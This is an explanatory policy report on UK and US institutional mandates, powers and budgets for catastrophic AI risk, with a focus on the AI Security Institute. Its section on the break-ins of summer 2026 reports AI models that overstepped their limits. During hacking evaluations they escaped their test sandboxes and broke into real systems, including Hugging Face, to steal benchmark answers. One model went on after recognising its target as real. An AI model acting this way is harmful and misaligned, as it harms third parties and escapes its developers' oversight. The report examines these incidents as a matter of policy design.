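# Institutional mandates and budgets for catastrophic AI risk in national AI strategies

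## What a national AI strategy can assign: duties, money and security interests

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence over the coming years and how it plans to achieve it. It usually covers research funding, skills, computing power, the use of AI in business and public services, and some plan for regulation. Some strategies also address the risk that the most capable AI systems could contribute to a disaster. Their treatment of it can range from a single paragraph to a named agency with a budget and legal powers.

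A national AI strategy seldom binds anyone on its own. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is typical. Ministers presented it to Parliament as a command paper, which Parliament does not have to vote on. It placed no legal duties on companies that a court could enforce. Binding force has to come from a law, an order or a budget. A law can oblige companies to act and let a regulator punish those that don't. An order from a president or prime minister binds the departments under them, but a successor can usually revoke it. A budget lets a body hire staff and buy computing time, but gives it no authority over anyone outside it.

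### Terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI contributes to harm on a national or global scale. For example, a model might guide a small group through making a dangerous virus. Much of the concern is about frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one in July 2026, but newer models displace older ones within months, which makes the category hard to write into law.

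An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. The most frequent example here is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. A mandate is the task a government formally gives a body, together with its legal basis and powers. For example, a regulator's mandate could consist of a duty to inspect frontier models, the statute that imposes that duty, and the power to demand documents from the models' developers.

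A named security interest is a threat that a strategy expressly says the state must guard against, or an asset or public function that it expressly says the state must protect. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, names several in its preview of the autumn Budget, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It wants critical infrastructure, public services and businesses to withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

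Two further labels describe strategies as a whole, and both can apply to the same document. An adoption-centred strategy aims mainly to promote the use of AI in business and public services, and spends most of its money on that. A security-focused design assigns named threats from AI to named bodies and gives those bodies money or powers to deal with them.

### Six questions

A government can easily mention catastrophic risk without making anyone responsible for it. Six questions help determine whether someone is responsible.

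1. Which body has the task? Where a strategy gives a job to "government" in general, each department can assume that another one has it in hand, and nobody in particular has to explain a failure.
2. On what legal basis? A minister who sets up a unit by administrative decision can close it the same way. Getting rid of a body that a statute created normally takes another statute.
3. With what powers? A body that can only ask to test a model depends on the developer's goodwill, and the developer can withdraw that goodwill at the moment when the results look bad. Legal powers to demand access, order changes or impose fines remove that dependence.
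4. With how much money, and for how long? Testing frontier models takes costly computing and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. Such people are hard to recruit into a body whose funding may stop next spring.
5. Against which named threats? "Safety" can cover anything from biased hiring software to engineered pandemics, and a body with a vague remit can satisfy it by working on the easier end. A named threat gives outsiders something to check the work against.
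6. Answerable to whom? A unit inside a ministry for economic growth hears different priorities from one that reports to a national security council. It also matters whether a legislature or an auditor ever sees the results.

How much an institution can do about a dangerous model depends on both its powers and its resources. A well-funded institute with no powers can discover that a model is dangerous but do little except publish the finding, while a regulator with strong powers may miss the danger if it has no technical staff.

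### How to read a budget figure

The same sum can mean different things depending on how far it has got through the budget process. Announced money is money that a minister has made public. Requested money is what a government has asked its legislature to approve. An appropriation is money that the legislature has voted for a stated purpose. Allocated money is the share of a larger sum that a ministry or agency has set aside for one body or programme, either before or after the vote, depending on the country.

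In the United States, the amounts at each stage of the budget process can differ widely. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested a cut of $325 million to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A House subcommittee instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, to $1.28 billion, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. The agreement that followed in January 2026 gave NIST $1.85 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service. The request alone would have suggested that the agency was shrinking. These figures cover all of NIST's work, so they do not show how much the AI testing centre received.

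The Congressional Research Service's *Earmarks and Limitations in Appropriations Bills* notes that Congress also need not fund every agency or purpose that the law authorises. A bill that creates an AI safety office may therefore leave it without money for staff. When Congress does provide money, it also shapes the agency's mandate by limiting how the money can be used. Under the statutes described in the Service's *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations*, an agency may spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it, and may not exceed its total or any cap that Congress has attached. An agency that wants to move money from standards research to testing models for biological risk has to find authority for the move.

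Budget figures also differ in how long the money is available. The *Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, sorts budget authority into one-year, multiple-year and no-year forms, according to how long an agency has to commit the money. A no-year sum stays available until the agency has used it. The bill that the House took up on 8 January 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026) made appropriations for the fiscal year ending on 30 September, so a one-year sum in it left an agency less than nine months to commit the money. In British announcements, the problem is more often a total with no obvious yearly rate. HM Treasury's October package offers £10 million per year for work on AI and jobs and an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Comparing the two requires knowing how many years the £120 million covers; over four years,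 it would come to £30 million a year.

The force of a set-aside depends on its wording and where it appears. "No less than" sets a minimum, while "up to" sets only a maximum, so an agency can comply with it by spending nothing. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a $100 million construction account from which at least $10 million must go to one project. For fiscal 2026, Federal Budget IQ found a minimum for AI work at NIST, "no less than $55,000,000", in the joint explanatory statement that accompanied the spending agreement. Set-asides in the text of an enacted law are legally binding, whereas an explanatory statement is not itself the statute, though agencies usually follow it.

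The last check is whether the money is new and whether all of it is cash. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a British laboratory backed by "up to £300mn" in government funding and company commitments. HM Treasury's announcement of the same day lists £100 million for the laboratory and up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those are the parts of the £300 million, as the arithmetic suggests, two thirds of the headline figure is free use of the companies' models, and that amount is a maximum. The £100 million is also part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, so adding £165 million to £300 million would count the £100 million twice.

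### The UK strategy of 2021

The UK's strategy of September 2021 is a ten-year plan "to make Britain a global AI superpower". It has three pillars: investing in the inputs to AI, such as skills, data and computing; spreading AI across every sector and region; and governing it in a way that encourages innovation and protects the public. The strategy is adoption-centred by the definition above, but it is a useful case because it addressed catastrophic risk quite directly more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

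Two passages do this. The first, on "the longer term", says the government will concentrate on systems that exist today but must take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The second, in the chapter on governance, says the government takes "seriously" the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose aims do not fit human ones. It then lists nearer dangers: deepfakes, targeted misinformation from authoritarian states, and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. The list was fair for 2021, but the second passage does not mention biological weapons, a threat that drew £165 million in British announcements five years later.

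The task went to the Office for AI, which the government had created under a 2018 industrial agreement, the AI Sector Deal, to look after AI policy across departments. Under the strategy, the Office was to "coordinate cross-government processes" for assessing long-term risk, including a look at how much technical expertise the government had. In a separate action, the government promised to study how to foresee and avert catastrophic risks, working with the security services, the military and prominent researchers. This action is listed in the summary under the next twelve months and beyond, and neither version of it names a lead. The government also promised "horizon scanning functions" within six months to increase its awareness of AI safety.

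All of these duties are about gathering information. The risk chapter did not require developers to let anyone test their models, and it gave the Office no power to request such tests. The only legal power the chapter cites is the National Security and Investment Act, which allows ministers to examine and block certain purchases of companies and assets. Under the strategy, ministers would use it against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". Because this use of the Act concerns who owns British AI companies, it does not address a dangerous model from a company whose owners raise no concerns.

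The risk chapter attaches no sum to any of this. Elsewhere the UK government says it has put more than £2.3 billion into AI "since 2014", but that figure covers the previous seven years and includes no new money for the strategy. Its listed components include £250 million for an AI laboratory in the health service, £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles and over £372 million of investment in AI companies. None of the listed items is for assessing catastrophic risk. The nearest thing to funding is a remark that a national research programme's emphasis on AI theory "will support safety", again without a figure.

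There was also little outside supervision. The Office for AI published the strategy, was responsible for delivering it, and was to monitor its own progress, with advice from an expert council and a set of indicators still to come. Four years later, the OECD's *National AI Strategy* (2025), the strategy's entry in an international policy database, listed its budget information as "Not available" and recorded that the strategy had been evaluated but that the results were not public. It named the AI Policy Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the implementing body, so the job had by then passed to a team with a different name in a different department.

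*Innovation and opportunity* (Kazim, Almeida and colleagues, 2021) treats the strategy primarily as a "signalling" document, which seems right on catastrophic risk. The strategy showed researchers, companies and other governments that Britain considered the subject respectable. Such a signal may well make it easier to set up a funded body later, though it would be hard to prove that it did so here. The strategy gave one office a coordinating role, with no new powers and no stated funding.

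### The break-ins of summer 2026

In 2021 the British government could treat an AI system escaping its developers' control as a matter for horizon scanning. In July 2026 this happened during a test at OpenAI. The company was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. To measure the most the models could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters that normally block such work. The test environment had no direct internet access, and its only opening was an internal service for installing software packages.

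According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers and took test solutions from its production database. Hugging Face's security staff detected the intrusion and stopped it. The scale of the attack emerged only in late August, when an investigation by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days, though earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200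 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

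The three models then acted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but this never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Two of the victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

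Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. This is plausible for a model that had good reason to think everything around it was staged, but harder to accept for Opus 4.7. In October the company disclosed that its agents had also meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

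None of these incidents was a catastrophe in the sense defined earlier, and the known damage was modest. They matter for the design of public bodies because they happened inside companies before release, during tests of how dangerous the models were, so a government body that examines only finished products would have examined these models only after the incidents.

American legislators responded within days. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bipartisan proposal of 24 July, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The proposal covers two of the six questions, the body and the power. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed to add rules on containing models during testing to a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, according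 to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for companies' AI agents, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026).

By November, the incidents had also led to the creation of an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House of Representatives, with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the caucus's launch statement, which mentions catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems and threats to national security. However, a caucus is an informal group of legislators and cannot spend public money or assign tasks to agencies.

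## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain already had a public body for testing unreleased AI models when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) began as a taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. Ministers knew little about frontier models beyond what the developers chose to tell them, so they wanted their own experts to examine the models directly. In November 2023, at the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. It was the world's first publicly backed institute of its kind, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

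The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced models, researching ways to make them safer, and sharing what it learned with ministers, other governments and researchers. It did not make the institute a regulator. The institute's work was to cover weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and effects on society such as biased outputs.

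### The new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. It gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It also formed a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name was meant to reflect the risks of AI being used to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

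Every item on that list is something people do with AI. In his statement to the Commons on the same day, Kyle cited the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and told MPs that risks might also come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He promised that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", so its remit includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

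The institute lost its interest in unfairness. A government statement quoted by GovInsider said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with data and AI in society, said the government appeared to be pivoting from safety towards national security. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about the defence laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could create new dangers.

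Hogarth had already said, in the announcement of the new name, that the institute had focused on security from the start. This is only partly convincing, since the founding paper had listed biased outputs among the things to test. The critics described the change correctly, but it is less clear whether it was a mistake. A small testing body cannot cover everything, and Britain's equality and data protection regulators already have legal powers to act against harms such as biased hiring software. Few other people in government could find out whether an unreleased model would help someone make a pathogen. The main loss is probably research on bias inside frontier models, which the regulators are poorly placed to do.

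The institute still addresses the risk of AI escaping human control, although the word "security" could have suggested a narrower focus. Its two directors raised this risk with the prime minister at the end of November 2026, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors warned that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Although "highly uncertain", they believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

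### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

Until July 2026 the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose ministers were also trying to attract AI companies to Britain. Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and broke up the department in his first week. As the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector moved there too.

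The institute has no basis in statute, so Burnham was able to move it without legislation, and a later prime minister could close it as easily. Four months after the move, the web page with the directors' letter still described the institute as part of the abolished department.

The reorganisation brought the institute closer to the prime minister but scattered related work across departments. The business department took over AI adoption by companies, along with frontier and emerging technologies, and the culture department got the government's AI incubator. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, worried that Burnham had spread AI policy so thinly "that no one is able to grasp it". The Investment Security Unit, which screens company takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act, moved in the opposite direction to the institute, from the Cabinet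 Office to the business department.

Within government, the lines of accountability lead to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet but is not a full member. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". On 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

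Such access is valuable, but much of it depends on who is prime minister. A successor could dissolve the committee or leave the adviser's post empty. Parliament has less power over the institute. The Commons committee that examined it in autumn 2026 is formally responsible for scrutinising the business department, which the institute has never been part of. The public could read the directors' warning in November because Burnham had asked them to publish it.

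### Testing by consent

The institute tests a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. The developer gives the institute's researchers access, they look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and the developer decides how to respond to the results. In *Guardrails for growth*, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that a developer will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen when the institute and the developer disagree about a model's safety.

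The first of these worries proved justified in September 2026. Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time by releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. About two weeks later, reports emerged that the institute would not get to test new models from either Anthropic or OpenAI. This was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month, as Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

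The government replied that the access would continue. Narayan gave that assurance in October, after what *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) calls "a White House hold". In a written answer on 3 December, *USA: Anthropic* (UK Parliament, 2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that the institute had strong relationships with the developers and "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". An opposition MP had asked whether ministers had discussed giving the US government power to halt the development of advanced AI. Elmore did not mention any equivalent power in Britain.

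The quick return of access counts in the government's favour, though the institute still missed at least one major release. The White House's part in the affair complicates the argument of critics, who tend to assume that companies refuse access because they fear the results. If the American government can hold up access, a company may be willing to cooperate but unable to. A British law compelling access would then subject the company to conflicting demands from two governments, and the American one has more influence over it.

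The voluntary approach is reasonable in that companies may show more to researchers who cannot fine them than to a regulator, and the committee itself credits voluntary cooperation for much of what the institute has achieved. But it leaves each company to decide how much to reveal. In November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about a report by METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The published version was redacted, and Anthropic refused to give the committee the full text because of its commercial sensitivity, but said it valued its work with the institute. White (2026) accepted in *METR’s Report on Artificial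 Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

Two further gaps would remain even if every developer cooperated with testing before release. First, an outside check just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins of summer 2026, and the committee lists controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap in British arrangements. Second, the institute can download open-weight models without permission, but unless the developer shares a model early, the institute gets it at the same time as everyone else, when it is too late to recall the copies.

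### The budget, year by year

The institute's core budget is easy to trace up to October 2026. DSIT's research spending plans, published on 30 October 2025, gave the institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year (April to March) and £60 million for each of the next four, a total of £240 million from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025).

The plan therefore began with a cut of 9%. The later sums also do not rise with prices, so at 2% inflation the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy about as much as £56.5 million in 2026/27. A footnote describes the funding as intended "to maintain current operations", a modest aim given how quickly AI changes. Over the same four years, DSIT planned to raise the annual budget of ARIA, its agency for ambitious long-term research, from £220 million to £400 million. The institute was to receive about 0.4% of the plan's £55.4 billion. DSIT said that its figures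 were only a guide, and it kept the freedom to move money between years and programmes.

The government changed course a year later, when HM Treasury's October 2026 package included an additional £120 million for the institute's work on testing new systems, research and technical standards. The rest of the package ranged from biosecurity to chip design. The Treasury did not say which years the £120 million covers, so the table uses two plausible periods and spreads the money evenly over each.

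| Financial year | Plan of October 2025 | With £120 million spread over four years | With £120 million spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66m | £66m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £90m | £60m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
| Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m | £360m | £360m |

Spreading the increase over three years rather than four seems more natural, because more than half of 2026/27 had passed when the Treasury announced it. This would raise the yearly budget by two thirds from April 2027. Either way, the four-year total grows by half.

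Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), put the institute's funding at £80 million a year in a speech on 5 December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This third figure matches neither column. It could include £20 million of the new money arriving in the current year, which would leave £100 million for the following three years, or about £33 million a year. If the institute instead received £20 million every year, the £120 million would last six years, beyond the end of the existing plan.

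Metreweli compared her £80 million with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year, a ratio of 25,000 to one. This somewhat overstates the institute's disadvantage, because much of the £2 trillion goes on building and running AI systems, and testing a model costs far less than creating it. Even £60 million a year is more than the US Commerce Department's testing centre receives. The ratio matters more for hiring, where the institute competes directly with the companies it tests.

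### What the money pays for

Researchers who can test frontier models are the institute's scarcest resource. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and advertised technical jobs at salaries from about £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but well below what leading AI companies offer. Paying 100 people the maximum salary would have cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of a £60 million budget. The rest has to cover pensions, other staff, computing and grants.

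The institute's budget does not cover all of its computing. The institute also has priority use of public machines such as Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the government announced in 2023. The budget therefore understates the institute's resources, and comparing it with the budget of a foreign institute that rents all its computing would be misleading.

By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. Its researchers measure how much a model can help with hacking or with laboratory work in chemistry and biology, and how well it can carry out long tasks by itself. They also attack the safeguards meant to stop a model from answering dangerous requests. Most of the models came from a handful of large companies, so it matters a great deal if one or two of them refuse to take part.

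The AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers, and puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. Its Challenge Fund offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund's subjects include protecting critical systems and keeping AI under human oversight.

The larger Alignment Project supports research on making AI systems act as their designers intend. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, and Microsoft and others also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

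Company money lets the institute support more research than its own budget would allow, but it also means that a developer whose models the institute tests helps pay for one of its main programmes. The institute already depends on these companies for access, and a financial tie gives it another reason to avoid conflict with them. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, reported that on the day the institute was renamed, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which raised a similar concern. Neither arrangement proves that the institute has been lenient with any developer.

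### Plans for a law

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later Britain still had no law on frontier AI, and the institute had moved closer to ministers.

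In October 2026 the government again sounded ready to act. Narayan said in a speech that "we will legislate wherever necessary" and called a major cyberattack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). But days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to settle how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

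The measure closest to becoming law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Ministers were also considering how the government could identify serious AI incidents and near misses. These steps would help the country withstand attacks and learn from them, but the government's account of the bill includes no power for the institute to test models.

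The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants much more. Its report of 18 November identifies ten gaps, including limited access to models and the lack of any duty to report incidents, any requirement for safety evidence before release, and any power to stop a deployment. The committee also found that nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable, and without that definition a power to stop dangerous models would be hard to use or to defend in court. It suggests that targeted laws may have to work alongside a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

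Burnham has so far focused mostly on the international part. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. One of the compact's four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. At home, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

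The disagreement became public over the first weekend of December. On Saturday, Metreweli argued that independent evaluation should become an established requirement for advanced AI, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines, and that it should extend to open-weight models. On Sunday, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter, he argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law could do little to constrain it and might deprive the country of access to the technology it needs for its own defence.

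In its report, the committee agrees with Reynolds that most of the leading developers have their headquarters beyond Britain's legal reach. They disagree about what a company would do if Britain made testing a condition of sale. Reynolds fears that it would keep its models out of the country. But a legal duty would add little work for a company that already lets the institute test its models, so the company would have little reason to withdraw over testing alone. His argument is stronger if the US government objects to the tests, or if the law also lets officials delay a release.

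In early December the government's position was to seek international agreement first, without a separate British requirement for independent testing. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the G20 talks conclude.

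## Adoption money and security money in the UK budgets of 2025 and 2026

By December 2026 British ministers had not made independent testing compulsory, but they had begun to spend much more on protection from AI. In June 2025 the AI Security Institute received 12% of the £2 billion the Treasury set aside for the government's main AI plan. About two thirds of the AI money the Treasury announced on 24 October 2026 was for security. These percentages overstate the shift, because departments are still spending the 2025 money and most of the new security money pays for defending the country with AI rather than for examining or controlling AI models.

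### The Action Plan and its £2 billion

Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and accepted all 50 of its recommendations, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review*. Starmer had made growth his central aim and, as Ball notes, believed it would depend partly on AI. The Treasury funded the plan in June through the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years at a time. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the science department, DSIT, received £2 billion to carry out the plan in full.

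Up to £500 million of this was for a new Sovereign AI Unit, which was to work with the state-owned British Business Bank to support "national AI champions". The AI Security Institute got £240 million, and a programme to fund PhD students got £48 million. In the review, the government also promised a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to supercomputers, but Civil Service World gives no separate figure for this. If the unit used its full allowance, about £1.2 billion would remain for computing and the rest of the plan.

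Few of these budget lines pay anyone to use AI. They mainly build up the British supply of computers, companies and trained people. The clearest adoption money was in a separate £1.9 billion for digital projects across government, which included AI tools for civil servants, a single patient record for the health service and the replacement of old computer systems. The £2 billion is therefore better described as industrial funding that includes money for a safety institute. The 12% may slightly understate the support for safety work, since the institute has priority use of some public supercomputers.

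DSIT ran nearly all of this until its break-up in July 2026. The Cabinet Office now both promotes AI in government and houses the body that tests AI for dangers. The founding description of the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government mentions growth, prosperity and transforming public services, but not security. Ministers later gave the Taskforce security work.

### The package of October 2026

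Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that, by the autumn, the break-ins during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic had put the government under pressure to act. John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, announced his AI package four days before his first Budget. HM Treasury listed four programmes, totalling £415 million, under the heading "AI Security": £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a centre that finds cyber vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield.

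The other lines were smaller. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds them up as follows:

- Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies: £60 million
- Sovereign AI's scheme for buying research and development: £60 million
- Partnerships with regional mayors: £30 million
- AI Economics Institute: £23 million, spread over three years
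- Academy for chip design: £18 million
- Challenge prize: £15 million

These make £206 million, and the whole package comes to £621 million. The security share is 415 divided by 621, or 67%.

The government did not present £621 million as a total, so the sum needs checking. HM Treasury's statement has the same figures for all four security programmes and for the Sovereign AI Fund. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists the same amounts for procurement, the partnerships, the economics institute and the academy. If EconoTimes were wrong about the prize, the security share would only move from 67% to 68%. A larger uncertainty is the £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs, which EconoTimes left out of its sum. Including three years of that funding would raise the total to £651 million and lower the security share to 64%.

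Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that on Budget day, 28 October, Healey added two items to the package: £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with AI systems that escape their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services. These bring the itemised total to £685 million, of which £479 million, or 70%, is for security. Koopman gives the headline figure as "more than £700m". Counting three years of the jobs research would raise the itemised total to £715 million, which would fit that figure, but this is a guess at how the Treasury calculated it.

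### Threats and responsible bodies

| Programme | Money | Threat named | Body responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Biological threats, including those that AI makes possible | AI Biosecurity Lab for £100m; several agencies involved in the rest |
| AI Security Institute (addition) | £120m | Risks from advanced AI models | The institute, within the Cabinet Office |
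| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | Cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the economy | The new centre |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure | No lead in HM Treasury's preview |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | AI systems operating outside their intended controls | The new unit |
| Cyber security for public services | £24m | Attacks on hospitals, schools and local authorities | No lead in Koopman's report |

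The threats are much clearer than those in the 2021 strategy, but the lines of responsibility are less clear. HM Treasury's preview does not name a department for either of the new cyber programmes, and Koopman's account of the Budget does not say where the agentic unit will sit. Officials presumably know, but until ministers say so publicly, a parliamentary committee cannot tell whom to question if the money achieves little.

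The biosecurity laboratory is described in more detail than the other new bodies. According to the Cabinet Office, it will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. It will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The other £65 million of the initiative is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens.

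The laboratory would limit the damage from an outbreak, whether it came from a weapon, an accident or nature. This makes the spending easier to justify, because it could be useful even if no one ever uses AI to make a biological weapon. It also means that much of the £165 million is ordinary health protection that uses AI. None of this would stop an AI model from helping someone make a pathogen. Preventing that still depends on the developers' safeguards and the AI Security Institute's tests.

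The cyber programmes also respond to weaknesses that exist with or without AI. In the week before the announcement, flaws known as PHP2Shell had taken government websites across Europe offline. Stan reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the BBC that AI tools had uncovered 500 previously unknown flaws in some public bodies' systems. The NERV Centre will use such tools to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, but HM Treasury's description of the centre includes no power to order owners, such as private water companies, to fix them.

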